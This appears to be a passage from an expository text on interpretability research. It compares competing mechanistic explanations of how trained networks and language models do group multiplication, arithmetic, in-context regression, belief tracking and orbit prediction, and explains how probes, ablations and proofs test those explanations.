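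In Chughtai and colleagues' main network, seven neurons learned the sign representation and 119 learned the standard representation. The sign representation explained 99.9% of the variance in the weights from its neurons to the outputs, and the standard representation explained 93.4% for its neurons. When the researchers removed the standard representation's matrix for the combined permutation from the neurons' activations, the loss rose from 0.0000024 to 7.55, above the 4.79 that comes from giving all 120 answers equal probability.

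That matrix accounted for only 11.3% of the variance in the standard neurons. The matrices of the two inputs accounted for 76.7% and the residual for 12.1%, but removing these made no difference to the loss. The loss therefore depended on the smallest of the three parts. The ablations did not show how ReLU neurons could multiply matrices, and Chughtai and colleagues left that step largely unexplained.

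Stander, Yu and colleagues (2023), in *Grokking Group Multiplication with Cosets*, trained networks of the same design and found a different mechanism. One kind of coset is the set of all shuffles that move the card in one given position to another given position, such as from position 5 to position 1. A neuron can check for this coset as follows:

1. The first shuffle moves the card in position 5 to some position i, which adds 2i − 6 to the neuron's input.
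2. The second shuffle moves the card in some position j to position 1, which adds 6 − 2j.
3. The total is 2(i − j). It is zero exactly when i = j, which means that the two shuffles together move the card from position 5 to position 1.

If the neuron is active, the combined shuffle does not make that move, so the output weights favour the shuffles outside the coset. A ReLU neuron misses the cases in which i is less than j, but a second neuron with the signs reversed covers them. Together, the 25 combinations of starting and final positions identify the shuffle without any neuron having to multiply matrices.

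Stander and colleagues trained 128 networks on permutations of five objects. In nearly all the neurons, the inputs were almost constant within the cosets of some subgroup (a set of permutations closed under combination). Removing the neurons that did not fit this pattern left accuracy unchanged in 126 networks and lowered it to 99% and 98% in the other two.

They argued that most of the evidence that the network multiplies matrices also fits a network that uses cosets. The trace in the standard representation equals the number of cards that two shuffles send to the same place, minus one. A network that counts the cosets that a candidate answer shares with the right answer therefore ranks the candidates the same way as one that computes the trace. Apart from the sign representation, they found no evidence of matrix multiplication.

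### What a proof-based comparison found

Stander and colleagues had also tested their account with interventions, all of which had the effects they expected. Wu, Jaburi and colleagues (2024), in *Towards a unified and verified understanding of group-operation networks*, repeated the interventions on networks that add modulo 53. Since 53 is prime, the numbers modulo 53 have no useful cosets, so those networks cannot use the coset mechanism. The table gives the average accuracy after each change:

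| Change | Permutations of five objects | Addition modulo 53 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 99.99% | 99.55% |
| Swap the embeddings of the two inputs | 1% | 3.85% |
| Reverse the sign of one input's contribution | 0% | 0% |
| Reverse both signs | 100% | 99.69% |
| Replace the ReLU with an absolute value | 100% | 99.88% |

The last change also lowered the loss in both cases, a result that Stander and colleagues had counted as evidence for cosets and against matrices. The interventions could have refuted the coset account, but their results support it only weakly.

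#### The structure both accounts had missed

Wu and colleagues then examined how the neurons fit together in 100 networks trained on permutations of five objects. The neuron in the coset example gives the five positions the values −4, −2, 0, 2 and 4. On their account, such values are the locations of the five corners of the four-dimensional shape along one direction. Each of the 25 ordered pairs of corners has at least one neuron, and all of these neurons use the same direction.

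Both earlier groups described single neurons correctly. Wu and colleagues prove that a neuron's input weights have this form exactly when they belong to a single representation and are constant on cosets. But neither earlier account included the shared direction that makes the neurons work together. Because of this direction, an answer's score depends only on how that answer differs from the right one, so the right answer leads by the same margin on all 14,400 pairs of inputs.

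The new account also explains a puzzling result from Chughtai and colleagues, whose networks learned the standard representation much more often than another one with matrices of the same size. The smallest set of vectors that the matrices merely rearrange has five members for the standard representation and ten for the other. A complete circuit therefore needs 25 neurons for the standard representation and 100 for the other.

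#### The proofs

To compare the explanations, Wu and colleagues built an idealised network for each one that follows it exactly, and calculated the right answer's lead over the other answers in that network. They then calculated a limit on how far the real network's outputs could be from the idealised ones. As in the majority example, the real network must be right wherever the lead exceeds this limit.

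| Basis of the proof | Average guaranteed accuracy |
|---|---|
| Running every pair | 100% |
| Cosets | 0% |
| Corners with a shared direction | 50.4% |

The third proof took 0.75 seconds on average, compared with 2.20 seconds for running every pair. Its guarantee averaged 50.4%, but it was at least 95% for 45% of the networks and zero for about half. Wu and colleagues inspected the failures and found 45 networks that did not fit the explanation, because the neurons used different directions or some pairs of corners were missing. All 100 networks had the properties that the two earlier groups had reported, so checking for those properties would not have revealed the differences that the attempted proofs did.

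The 0% for cosets is weaker evidence against the coset account than it looks. The account doesn't specify which values a neuron should give to the cosets, or how the output weights should vary, so the proof had to assume the worst case for both. Wu and colleagues concede that some of their assumptions may have been stricter than necessary. Although a tight bound is strong evidence for an explanation, a poor bound may only mean that nobody has found a good proof.

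McCracken and colleagues later said the coset findings refuted the claim that networks multiply representations for all such tasks. But Wu and colleagues' results suggest that, at least for the networks they could explain, the networks contain both the representations and the cosets, and the mistake was to treat either as a complete algorithm.

### Four checks on a residual

1. Find the inputs on which the residual is larger than the formula's lead. Its average size does not identify them. The four affine rules that fit block 3 of TurboAE-binary equally well, for instance, each fail on a different eight of the 32 inputs.
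2. Look for structure by analysing the residual in the same way as the original outputs or weights. In Yip and colleagues' main network, the phases of the second frequency followed those of the first, while the phases of the fourth-strongest frequency showed no pattern. A pattern that recurs in networks with other random seeds is unlikely to be noise.
3. Remove the residual, and in a separate run keep nothing else. In Chughtai and colleagues' network, 5.96% of the variance in the output weights lay outside the two representations. Removing that part lowered the loss by 12%, and keeping only that part raised it to 4.80, about the same as guessing. The researcher should measure the right answer's lead as well as accuracy, especially on the inputs from the first check, because a correction like the second frequency may change only the lead.
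4. Test whether the error grows on inputs outside the original test. The short formulas for Deepcode came close to the network's error rate on a noisy channel but not on a better one. Even a proof depends on how often each input occurs. Gross and colleagues' guarantee of 95.3% assumes that all sequences are equally likely, and if the sequences in actual use are unusual, most of them could belong to the remaining 4.7%. The researcher should also repeat the test on each new network, since *Math for AI safety* (2026) points out that two networks with equally low training loss can behave differently on unfamiliar inputs if training found a different algorithm in each.

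## Applying the checks to language models and other sequence models

A researcher can test an explanation of modular addition on every possible input, but a language model has too many possible inputs for that. Each test therefore covers a chosen sample, and the choice can determine the result. Lee and colleagues give the example of GloVe, a set of word vectors. Adding and subtracting these vectors solved 75% of analogies such as "man is to woman as king is to what?" in one collection, but fewer than 30% in a larger one. Lee and colleagues also point out that evidence about one language model may not hold for the next.

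A language model also uses the same activations for many purposes, so several mechanisms can contribute to one answer. The available theory usually covers only part of the behaviour. For example, a formula for addition does not explain how a model recognises that a question calls for addition, or how it writes the result digit by digit.

### Addition on a helix

Kantamneni and Tegmark (2025), in *Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition*, studied how GPT-J, Pythia-6.9B and Llama 3.1 8B add two numbers from 0 to 99. Each of these models reads a number in this range as a single token, the unit of text that a language model processes. They propose that the activations for a number a follow the formula

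h(a) = C · (a, cos(2πa/T), sin(2πa/T), …), with T = 2, 5, 10 and 100,

where C is a fitted matrix. The first term places the numbers along a line, and each pair of waves places them on a circle, so the whole shape is a generalised helix. For example, 37 and 47 share a point on the circle of period 10, which depends only on the last digit, but they lie at different points along the line.

According to Kantamneni and Tegmark, the models add with a version of the clock algorithm. In GPT-J, attention heads copy the helices for a and b to the last token, MLP blocks 14 to 18 combine them into the helix for a + b, and later blocks turn this helix into an answer.

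To test whether the model uses the helix, they ran it on a problem a′ + b, replaced the activations for a′ with the fitted helix for a, and measured how much the logit of a + b rose. For comparison, they inserted the full activations for a, the same number of principal components, or a polynomial with the same number of terms. The table gives the rise in GPT-J at the best layer for addition and for some other tasks:

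| Task | Full activations | Principal components | Helix | Polynomial |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| a + b | 8.34 | 6.13 | 7.21 | 3.09 |
| a − 23 | 7.45 | 6.16 | 7.05 | 2.93 |
| a ÷ 5, rounded down | 5.48 | 5.24 | 4.55 | 4.55 |
| a × 1.5 | 7.86 | 6.65 | 5.16 | 4.84 |
| Solve x − a = 0 | 6.70 | 4.77 | 4.56 | 2.98 |

For addition, the helix keeps 86% of the effect of the full activations and does better than the principal components. A helix fitted to the numbers in shuffled order has no causal effect, so flexibility alone doesn't explain the helix's success. On the last three tasks the principal components do better, which suggests the activations contain further structure that the helix leaves out.

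The evidence for the steps of the clock algorithm is weaker. At the last token, a helix for a + b describes the activations well, and in some layers its nine terms work better than 27 principal components. But any method that produces the sum in a periodic code, including the pizza algorithm, would result in the same helix. Kantamneni and Tegmark acknowledge that they could not isolate the calculation that turns the two angles into one.

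### Periodic structure without usable remainders

The evidence for the helix included a Fourier analysis of GPT-J's activations, which showed peaks at periods of 2, 5 and 10. In *Convergent Evolution*, Fu, Zhou and colleagues (2026) found the same peaks in every system they examined, from large transformers to older word vectors. The peaks even appeared in a count of how often each number occurs in the training text.

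They then trained several models of about 300 million parameters on the same text, including a transformer and an LSTM, a type of recurrent network. The LSTM's embeddings had a larger peak at period 10 than the transformer's, but a linear probe on the LSTM's embeddings identified a number's last digit no better than chance. The probe on the transformer's embeddings scored 85 on a scale where 0 is chance and 100 is perfect.

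A peak can exist even when the remainder can't be read off. For example, each number from 0 to 999 can be placed on a line at r + Bm, where r and m are its remainder and quotient on division by 2. The size of the peak at period 2 depends only on the gap between the average positions of the even and odd numbers, which is 1 whatever B is. If B is 0.001, every even number lies below 0.5 and every odd number at 1 or above, so one threshold separates them. If B is 10, even and odd numbers alternate along the line, and the best threshold classifies only 50.1% of them correctly.

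Fu and colleagues proved in general that a Fourier peak is necessary but not sufficient for a linear probe to read the remainder. When they replaced every number in the training text with one drawn at random according to the overall frequencies, the peaks remained but the probes' accuracy fell to chance. Fourier peaks in a language model are therefore very weak evidence that it has learned to do anything with numbers. The patching results for the helix are much better evidence, because they depend on what the later layers do with the helix.

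### A bag of heuristics

In *Arithmetic Without Algorithms*, Nikankin, Reusch and colleagues (2024) examined GPT-J, Pythia-6.9B and two Llama 3 models. They propose instead that the models combine many narrow rules, each carried out by a single neuron. For example, on 226 − 68, one neuron in Llama 3 8B responds because the answer lies between 150 and 180, and it raises the logits of all the answers in that range. Other neurons respond to other patterns, such as an even first number. Together, these rules favour the correct answer, 158, although none of them identifies it alone.

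About 200 neurons per layer, or 1.5%, were enough for Llama 3 8B to answer correctly. Nikankin and colleagues used an automatic procedure to match 91% of these neurons to types of rule. When they set all the neurons of one type to zero, accuracy on problems to which the rule applied fell by an average of 29 percentage points from about 95%. It fell less on other problems.

The account explains errors less well. If the model fails because too few rules apply, wrong answers should have fewer matching neurons than right ones. In a sample of 50 right and 50 wrong answers, the wrong answers had more. The matching neurons did add less to the right answer's logit when the model was wrong, but the average difference was small.

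The two accounts may describe many of the same neurons. A neuron that follows a wave of period 2 distinguishes even numbers from odd ones. A wave of period 10 can peak at numbers that end in 7, and the top of a slow wave covers a range of neighbouring numbers. Nikankin and colleagues matched a neuron to a rule using a threshold of 0.6 for the overlap between the neuron's strongest inputs and those the rule predicts, and a periodic neuron could easily pass.

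The accounts differ more clearly on how the neurons work together. The clock algorithm requires the neurons of each period to jointly produce the angle of the sum, while a bag of heuristics only needs more rules to favour the right answer than any other answer.

### A circle of months that does not do the adding

In *Arithmetic in the Wild*, Feucht, Haklay and colleagues (2026) tested how neurons in Llama 3.1 8B work together to answer questions such as "what month is six months after August?" The model adds 6 and 8 to get 14, then converts 14 to February. It represents the months on a circle, but it doesn't find the answer by moving six steps round that circle, as the clock algorithm would modulo 12.

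An interchange intervention can help distinguish the two possibilities. Sums of 3 and 15 both lead to March, so they would be the same point on a circle of 12 months. Feucht and colleagues used distributed alignment search to find the directions that hold the result, then copied the activations along those directions from month questions into ordinary addition problems. The model then gave different numbers for 3 and 15. More than 60% of its answers were the predicted sum or that sum plus 100, and none was the name of a month.

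The intervention also worked in the other direction. Copying the result of 6 + 8 into a question about months made the model answer "February". Across months, weekdays and hours, at least 40% of such interventions at layer 18 gave the predicted answer. By contrast, probes could not reliably find a circle for the answer at the last token until layers 22 to 25, after the model had done the addition.

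Copying can also show where an error arises. The researchers took questions the model got wrong, such as "what month is twenty months after October?", and copied their results into addition problems. The correct sum (30 for this question) appeared 63% of the time, so the model had often added correctly and then failed to convert the sum to a month.

In layer 18, just 28 neurons, about 0.2% of the MLP block, do most of the addition. Setting them to zero lowered accuracy on ordinary addition from 95% to 24%, while setting the rest of the block to zero lowered it only to 86%. The 28 neurons form groups with periods of 2, 5, 10, 20, 50 and 100. For 18 + 4, the outputs of each group sum to a vector pointing to the position of 22 on that group's circle.

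The clock explanation fits this joint behaviour better than a collection of independent rules does. In the questions about months, days and hours, about 17 of the 28 neurons also multiply a signal from one number by a signal from the other, an operation the clock needs. In ordinary addition, however, both signals already mix the two numbers, and there is no evidence here that the products follow the clock's formulas. When the researchers tried to control the answer by changing only the circles, they had to make the new signals ten times their normal size, so later layers probably use more than the circles.

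### Four questions about one probe

Distributed alignment search can find misleading directions, and so can a probe. Kumar, Prasad and colleagues (2026), in *Linear Probes to Bayesian Manifolds*, therefore asked four separate questions about quantities that a model might use in two-digit addition and multiplication:

1. Can a linear map read the quantity from the activations?
2. Do the activations form a recognisable shape, such as a circle or a helix?
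3. Does the shape belong to this quantity or come from a related one?
4. Does removing the shape change the model's answers?

They tested 108 quantities at five layers of the three models that Kantamneni and Tegmark had studied, for a total of 1,620 cases. The quantity was decodable in 89% of them. This is a weak test, because it requires only that the average activations for different values vary more than they do with shuffled labels. Depending on the model and task, 78% to 91% of pairs of quantities had directions that overlapped more than chance would explain.

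The overlap matters because quantities in arithmetic depend on one another. In 23 × 17 = 391, the last digit of the answer comes from 3 × 7 = 21, so a probe trained to find the 1 could succeed by finding the 21. To check for this, Kumar and colleagues listed the related quantities in advance, removed their directions from the activations, and refitted the shapes. They say a quantity owns its shape if the evidence for that shape over a smooth curve becomes stronger after the removal, and inherits it otherwise.

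The later questions cover 1,330 cases, pooled over three ways of preparing the activations:

| Result | Cases or effect |
|---|---|
| The quantity owns its shape | 253 (19%) |
| The quantity inherits its shape | 1,077 (81%) |
| Accuracy lost when all the probe's directions are removed | 12.6 points |
| Accuracy lost when only the shape's directions are removed | 7.7 points |
| Passes all four tests | 46 (3.5%) |

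The shapes support a modified version of the helix. The best fit was usually a ribbon, a helix whose radius changes with the value.

Removing the shape clearly affected the right answer's logit in 41% of the cases where the quantity owned its shape and in 42% of the cases where it inherited it. Whether a quantity owns its shape therefore does not indicate whether the model uses it, and the figure of 46 does not mean that the models use only 3.5% of these quantities. For some quantities, the arithmetic also makes an inherited shape the expected result. The last digit of a product, for example, inherited its shape in all 30 cases, as it should if it depends on another quantity that the model also represents. The study is most useful as a warning about labels, because a probe for one quantity may find directions that the model uses for a different quantity.

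### Numbers in a newer model

All these models write a two-digit number as one token. Kantamneni and Tegmark expected that models which write each digit separately would need additional algorithms, and newer results support this. *Beyond the Readout* (Juan, Ferrando de las Morenas and colleagues, 2026) examines Gemma 4 12B, which writes numbers digit by digit. Distributed alignment search found 22 directions near the end of the network that control the answer. The 11 closest to Fourier features accounted for only 23% of the effect, compared with 84% in Llama 3.1 8B.

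Some of the other directions store digits for later. The researchers separated the 22 directions into nine that the output layer uses to choose the next digit and 13 that it cannot read. They then took pairs of numbers with the same first digit, such as 52 and 57, and swapped only the values along those 13 directions. The first digit stayed the same, but in 77.6% of cases the second digit changed to that of the other number.

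The same study shows how much a result can depend on the alignment map. Directions that controlled the answer to a written problem worked only partly when the same kind of problem appeared in an image, and transfer between text and images recovered an average of 53.2% of the effect. A single rotation and rescaling raised the average to 91.4%, while a random rotation did not work. The model therefore arranges numbers in nearly the same way for text and images, but along different directions.

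Errors are evidence of further mechanisms. *Close enough?* (2026) reports, in its review of earlier work, that some models use separate circuits for units, tens and hundreds even when a three-digit number is one token. Their wrong answers to long additions tend to be off by one because noise pushes a carry signal over a boundary.

As of late 2026, there is good causal evidence that Llama 3.1 8B uses periodic number codes, and much less that Gemma 4 does. Neither the clock nor the bag of heuristics is yet complete enough to replace the model's calculation and reproduce its mistakes.

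### Fitting a line to examples in the prompt

Language models can learn a task from a few examples in the prompt without any change to their weights, an ability called in-context learning. In a simple version, the prompt contains pairs (x₁, y₁) to (x_N, y_N) that follow an unknown linear rule y = Wx, and the model has to predict y for a new x.

von Oswald, Niklasson and colleagues (2022), in *Transformers Learn In-Context by Gradient Descent*, propose that a transformer does this by gradient descent, the method that engineers use to train networks in the first place. It would start with W = 0 and adjust W in small steps to reduce the squared error on the examples. With learning rate η, the prediction after one step is

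(η/N) · Σ yᵢ(xᵢ · x).

An attention layer can calculate this sum exactly if it leaves out the softmax, a function that normally turns the inner products into positive weights that add up to 1. For each earlier position, the layer computes an inner product, here between xᵢ and the new x, and uses the result to weight a value, here yᵢ.

The formula also predicts specific mistakes. Suppose the rule is y = 2x, the learning rate is 0.4 and the new x is 3. With the examples (1, 2) and (2, 4), one step gives W = 0.2 × (2 + 8) = 2 and the correct prediction, 6. If both examples are (1, 2), one step gives W = 0.2 × (2 + 2) = 0.8 and a prediction of 2.4. Ordinary least squares, which finds the best-fitting line directly, predicts 6 both times.

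#### The match in small networks

Von Oswald and colleagues trained a single attention layer without softmax on random regression problems with ten inputs and ten examples. They found close agreement with one step of gradient descent in several tests:

- The two made almost the same predictions on 10,000 new problems.
- After a correction for scale, the trained weights matched the ones the researchers had worked out by hand. Averaging the two sets of weights did not change the loss.
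- When the inputs were larger than in training, both got worse in the same way, because the learning rate no longer suited the problem.

The last result is especially good evidence, since a network that had learned least squares would not have failed in that way. But a single layer of this kind can only add up products of its inputs, so it could have learned few other methods.

Networks with two or five layers match gradient descent less exactly, and did better than the same number of gradient descent steps. Von Oswald and colleagues introduced a variant called GD++ to describe them. It also transforms the inputs between steps, to correct for the error changing faster in some directions than in others. Describing the five-layer network took ten extra fitted parameters, and averaging its weights with the hand-made ones now raised the loss. GD++ predicts the network's outputs well, but the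 evidence about how the network computes them is weaker than for one layer. With softmax and other standard parts, the agreement was still good but not as close.

#### Other algorithms with the same answers

Akyürek and co-authors proposed a similar but more complicated construction in 2022, in which several layers together perform one step of gradient descent. They showed that trained transformers perform about as well as gradient descent, but von Oswald and colleagues point out that this does not show that training finds the constructed weights. According to a summary in Shen, Mishra and Khashabi (2023), *Do pretrained Transformers Learn In-Context by Gradient Descent?*, Akyürek and co-authors saw gradient descent only in small models, and larger ones behaved more like least squares.

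Gradient descent approaches the least-squares answer if it takes enough steps, so the final predictions may not distinguish the two. How quickly the predictions improve from layer to layer is more informative. *Transformers Learn to Achieve Second-Order Convergence Rates for In-Context Linear Regression* (2023) argues that transformers use a second-order method, which takes curvature into account. If gradient descent halves the error at each step, an error of 0.5 becomes 0.25, 0.125 and 0.063. A typical second-order method squares the error at each step, giving 0.25, 0.063 and 0.004. GD++ also corrects for curvature, so part of this disagreement is about how much an algorithm can differ from plain gradient descent and still count as gradient descent.

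#### Objections for pretrained language models

All these networks were trained only on regression problems. Shen and colleagues asked whether the claim holds for models trained on ordinary text, and raised several objections, some stronger than others.

One objection is that in von Oswald and colleagues' construction, more than 99.99% of the entries in some matrices would be zero for a model the size of LLaMA-7B, whereas LLaMA-7B's actual matrices have far fewer values near zero. This objection is weak because the construction is not unique. Only certain products of the matrices have to match, and rotating the activation space can fill a matrix with nonzero entries without changing what the network computes.

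Changing the order of the examples is a better test. Gradient descent on a batch of examples gives the same result in any order. When Shen and colleagues put eight examples in ten different orders, LLaMA-7B's predictions varied considerably, and more than those of a model fine-tuned with common variants of gradient descent that do depend on order. This rules out an exact match with batch gradient descent, least squares or any other method that ignores order, but it does not show which algorithm the model uses.

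Shen and colleagues also compared in-context learning with actual fine-tuning on the same examples, across four text-classification tasks. The ten most likely next tokens overlapped less between the two methods than between runs of in-context learning with the examples in different orders. Fine-tuning on eight examples gave accuracy between 36% and 49%, and it took 512 examples to reach 65% to 75%.

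This is good evidence that a pretrained model does not learn from its prompt as it would from fine-tuning. It is less clear evidence against the original proposal, in which gradient descent adjusts a small regression model inside the network. Shen and colleagues fine-tuned either the whole network or one matrix in a single layer. They acknowledge that they could not search every possible part, and they leave the equivalence as an open hypothesis. A direct test would find the activations that represent W, overwrite them to encode another rule, and check whether the model's prediction for the new x changes to match.

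### Beliefs about a hidden state

A system that predicts a sequence may need to track a hidden state of the process that produces it. Suppose a machine has two hidden states, A and B, and switches between them with probability 0.1 after each symbol. It produces a 1 with probability 0.8 in state A and 0.2 in state B. An observer who initially considers the two states equally likely and then sees a 1 should raise the probability of A to 0.8. Because the machine may then switch states, the probability of A at the next step is 0.8 × 0.9 + 0.2 × 0.1 = 0.74. This probability is called a belief state, and Bayes' rule gives the exact update after each symbol.

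In *Transformers Represent Belief State Geometry in their Residual Stream* (2024), Shai and co-authors trained small transformers on sequences from machines like this one. If a machine has three hidden states, each belief is a point in a triangle, and for one machine the possible beliefs form a fractal. A linear map from the transformer's activations into the triangle reproduced this fractal, which became clearer during training.

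A high R² would not be enough to establish this. In the two-state example, a linear probe on the raw symbols, without any network, explains about 97% of the variance in the belief. The best linear map is a weighted sum of the symbols, in which each symbol has 58% of the weight of the one after it. A network that only kept such a sum could therefore pass a probe for the belief. The fine detail of the fractal is stronger evidence than the overall fit because it depends on the exact form of the update.

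Shai and co-authors also had to rule out that the activations merely reflected the network's prediction of the next symbol. They used a machine that repeatedly produces two random bits followed by their XOR. With this machine, different beliefs can give the same prediction for the next symbol but different predictions for later ones. Distances between activations matched distances between beliefs much more closely than those between next-symbol predictions. For this machine, the last layer alone did not contain the full set of beliefs, so the researchers had to combine the activations from all the layers.

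None of this shows that the network performs the Bayesian update. The update works through the sequence one symbol at a time, whereas an attention layer processes all the earlier symbols at once. In *Constrained Belief Updates Explain Geometric Structures in Transformer Representations* (2025), Piotrowski and co-authors worked out that a single attention layer can instead add up a separate contribution from each earlier symbol, which gives only part of the exact update. From this constraint they predicted the layer's attention pattern, the vectors it adds and the shapes its activations form, and found them in trained transformers. Later layers refine the result.

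So the activations contain something close to the exact beliefs, but the network computes them with a parallel method rather than the textbook recursion. These tests also require knowing the machine that produced the data. Nobody knows this for ordinary text, so we have no exact beliefs to compare with a large language model's activations.

### Predicting orbits without Newton's laws

Kepler could predict where a planet would go from the shape of its orbit, decades before Newton explained that shape by gravity. A network that predicts orbits accurately might have learned either the shapes of orbits or the force that produces them. *What Has a Foundation Model Found?* (Vafa et al., 2025) proposes a way to tell which by fine-tuning the network on a new task.

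Many rules can fit a small set of examples, and the method relies on this. Suppose the force on a planet is 8 at distance 1 and 2 at distance 2. If force falls with the square of the distance, it will be 0.5 at distance 4. If it falls along a straight line, it will be −10. Both rules fit the two examples, so a model's answer at distance 4 shows which rule it tends to learn. If pretraining has taught a model to represent orbits in terms of masses, distances and forces, a few examples should be enough for it to extend the pattern correctly.

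The general version of the test doesn't need a formula. In Newtonian mechanics, the future depends only on the current state (the masses, positions and velocities). After fine-tuning on many small tasks that depend only on the state, a model that relies on the state should give similar answers for two histories that end in the same state. It should also be able to learn different answers for histories that end in different states.

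Vafa and co-authors trained a transformer on simulated planetary systems until it predicted trajectories very accurately. They then fine-tuned it to predict the force on a planet, and it did poorly. They also took the sizes of the predicted forces and used symbolic regression to search for a short formula that fit them. The formulas looked nothing like Newton's law and differed from one sample of planetary systems to another. The same search recovered Newton's law from the predictions of a comparison model that had access to the true state, so the search method did not cause the failure.

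Similarly, models that predicted legal moves well in the board game Othello tended, after fine-tuning, to treat different boards alike if those boards allowed the same next moves. Knowing the allowed moves is enough to predict a legal next move, but it leaves out much of the board.

The test measures whether the model readily builds on information about the force. This is closer to what people usually mean by learning Newtonian mechanics than whether the activations contain that information. A failure doesn't show that the force is absent from the activations because, as the engineering sketches showed, a model can contain information that a probe can read and yet not use it when asked. A failure might also depend on how the researchers trained the network.

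Work from 2026 suggests that the training matters a great deal. In *From Kepler to Newton*, Liu, Sanborn and co-authors trained transformers to predict positions as continuous numbers and added noise to the inputs, after which the models learned to fit ellipses. When the researchers also restricted attention to the most recent positions, the models represented forces instead. There is a simple reason why this could happen. From two successive positions, the next one is approximately

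x(t + 1) ≈ 2x(t) − x(t − 1) + acceleration,

if each step takes one unit of time. A network that sees only two positions has to work out the acceleration, and therefore the force, while a network that sees a long history can fit the orbit's shape. A probe for the force still needs an untrained network as a baseline, because the force on a planet is a smooth function of its position over most of an orbit, and wide random layers make such functions easy to read.
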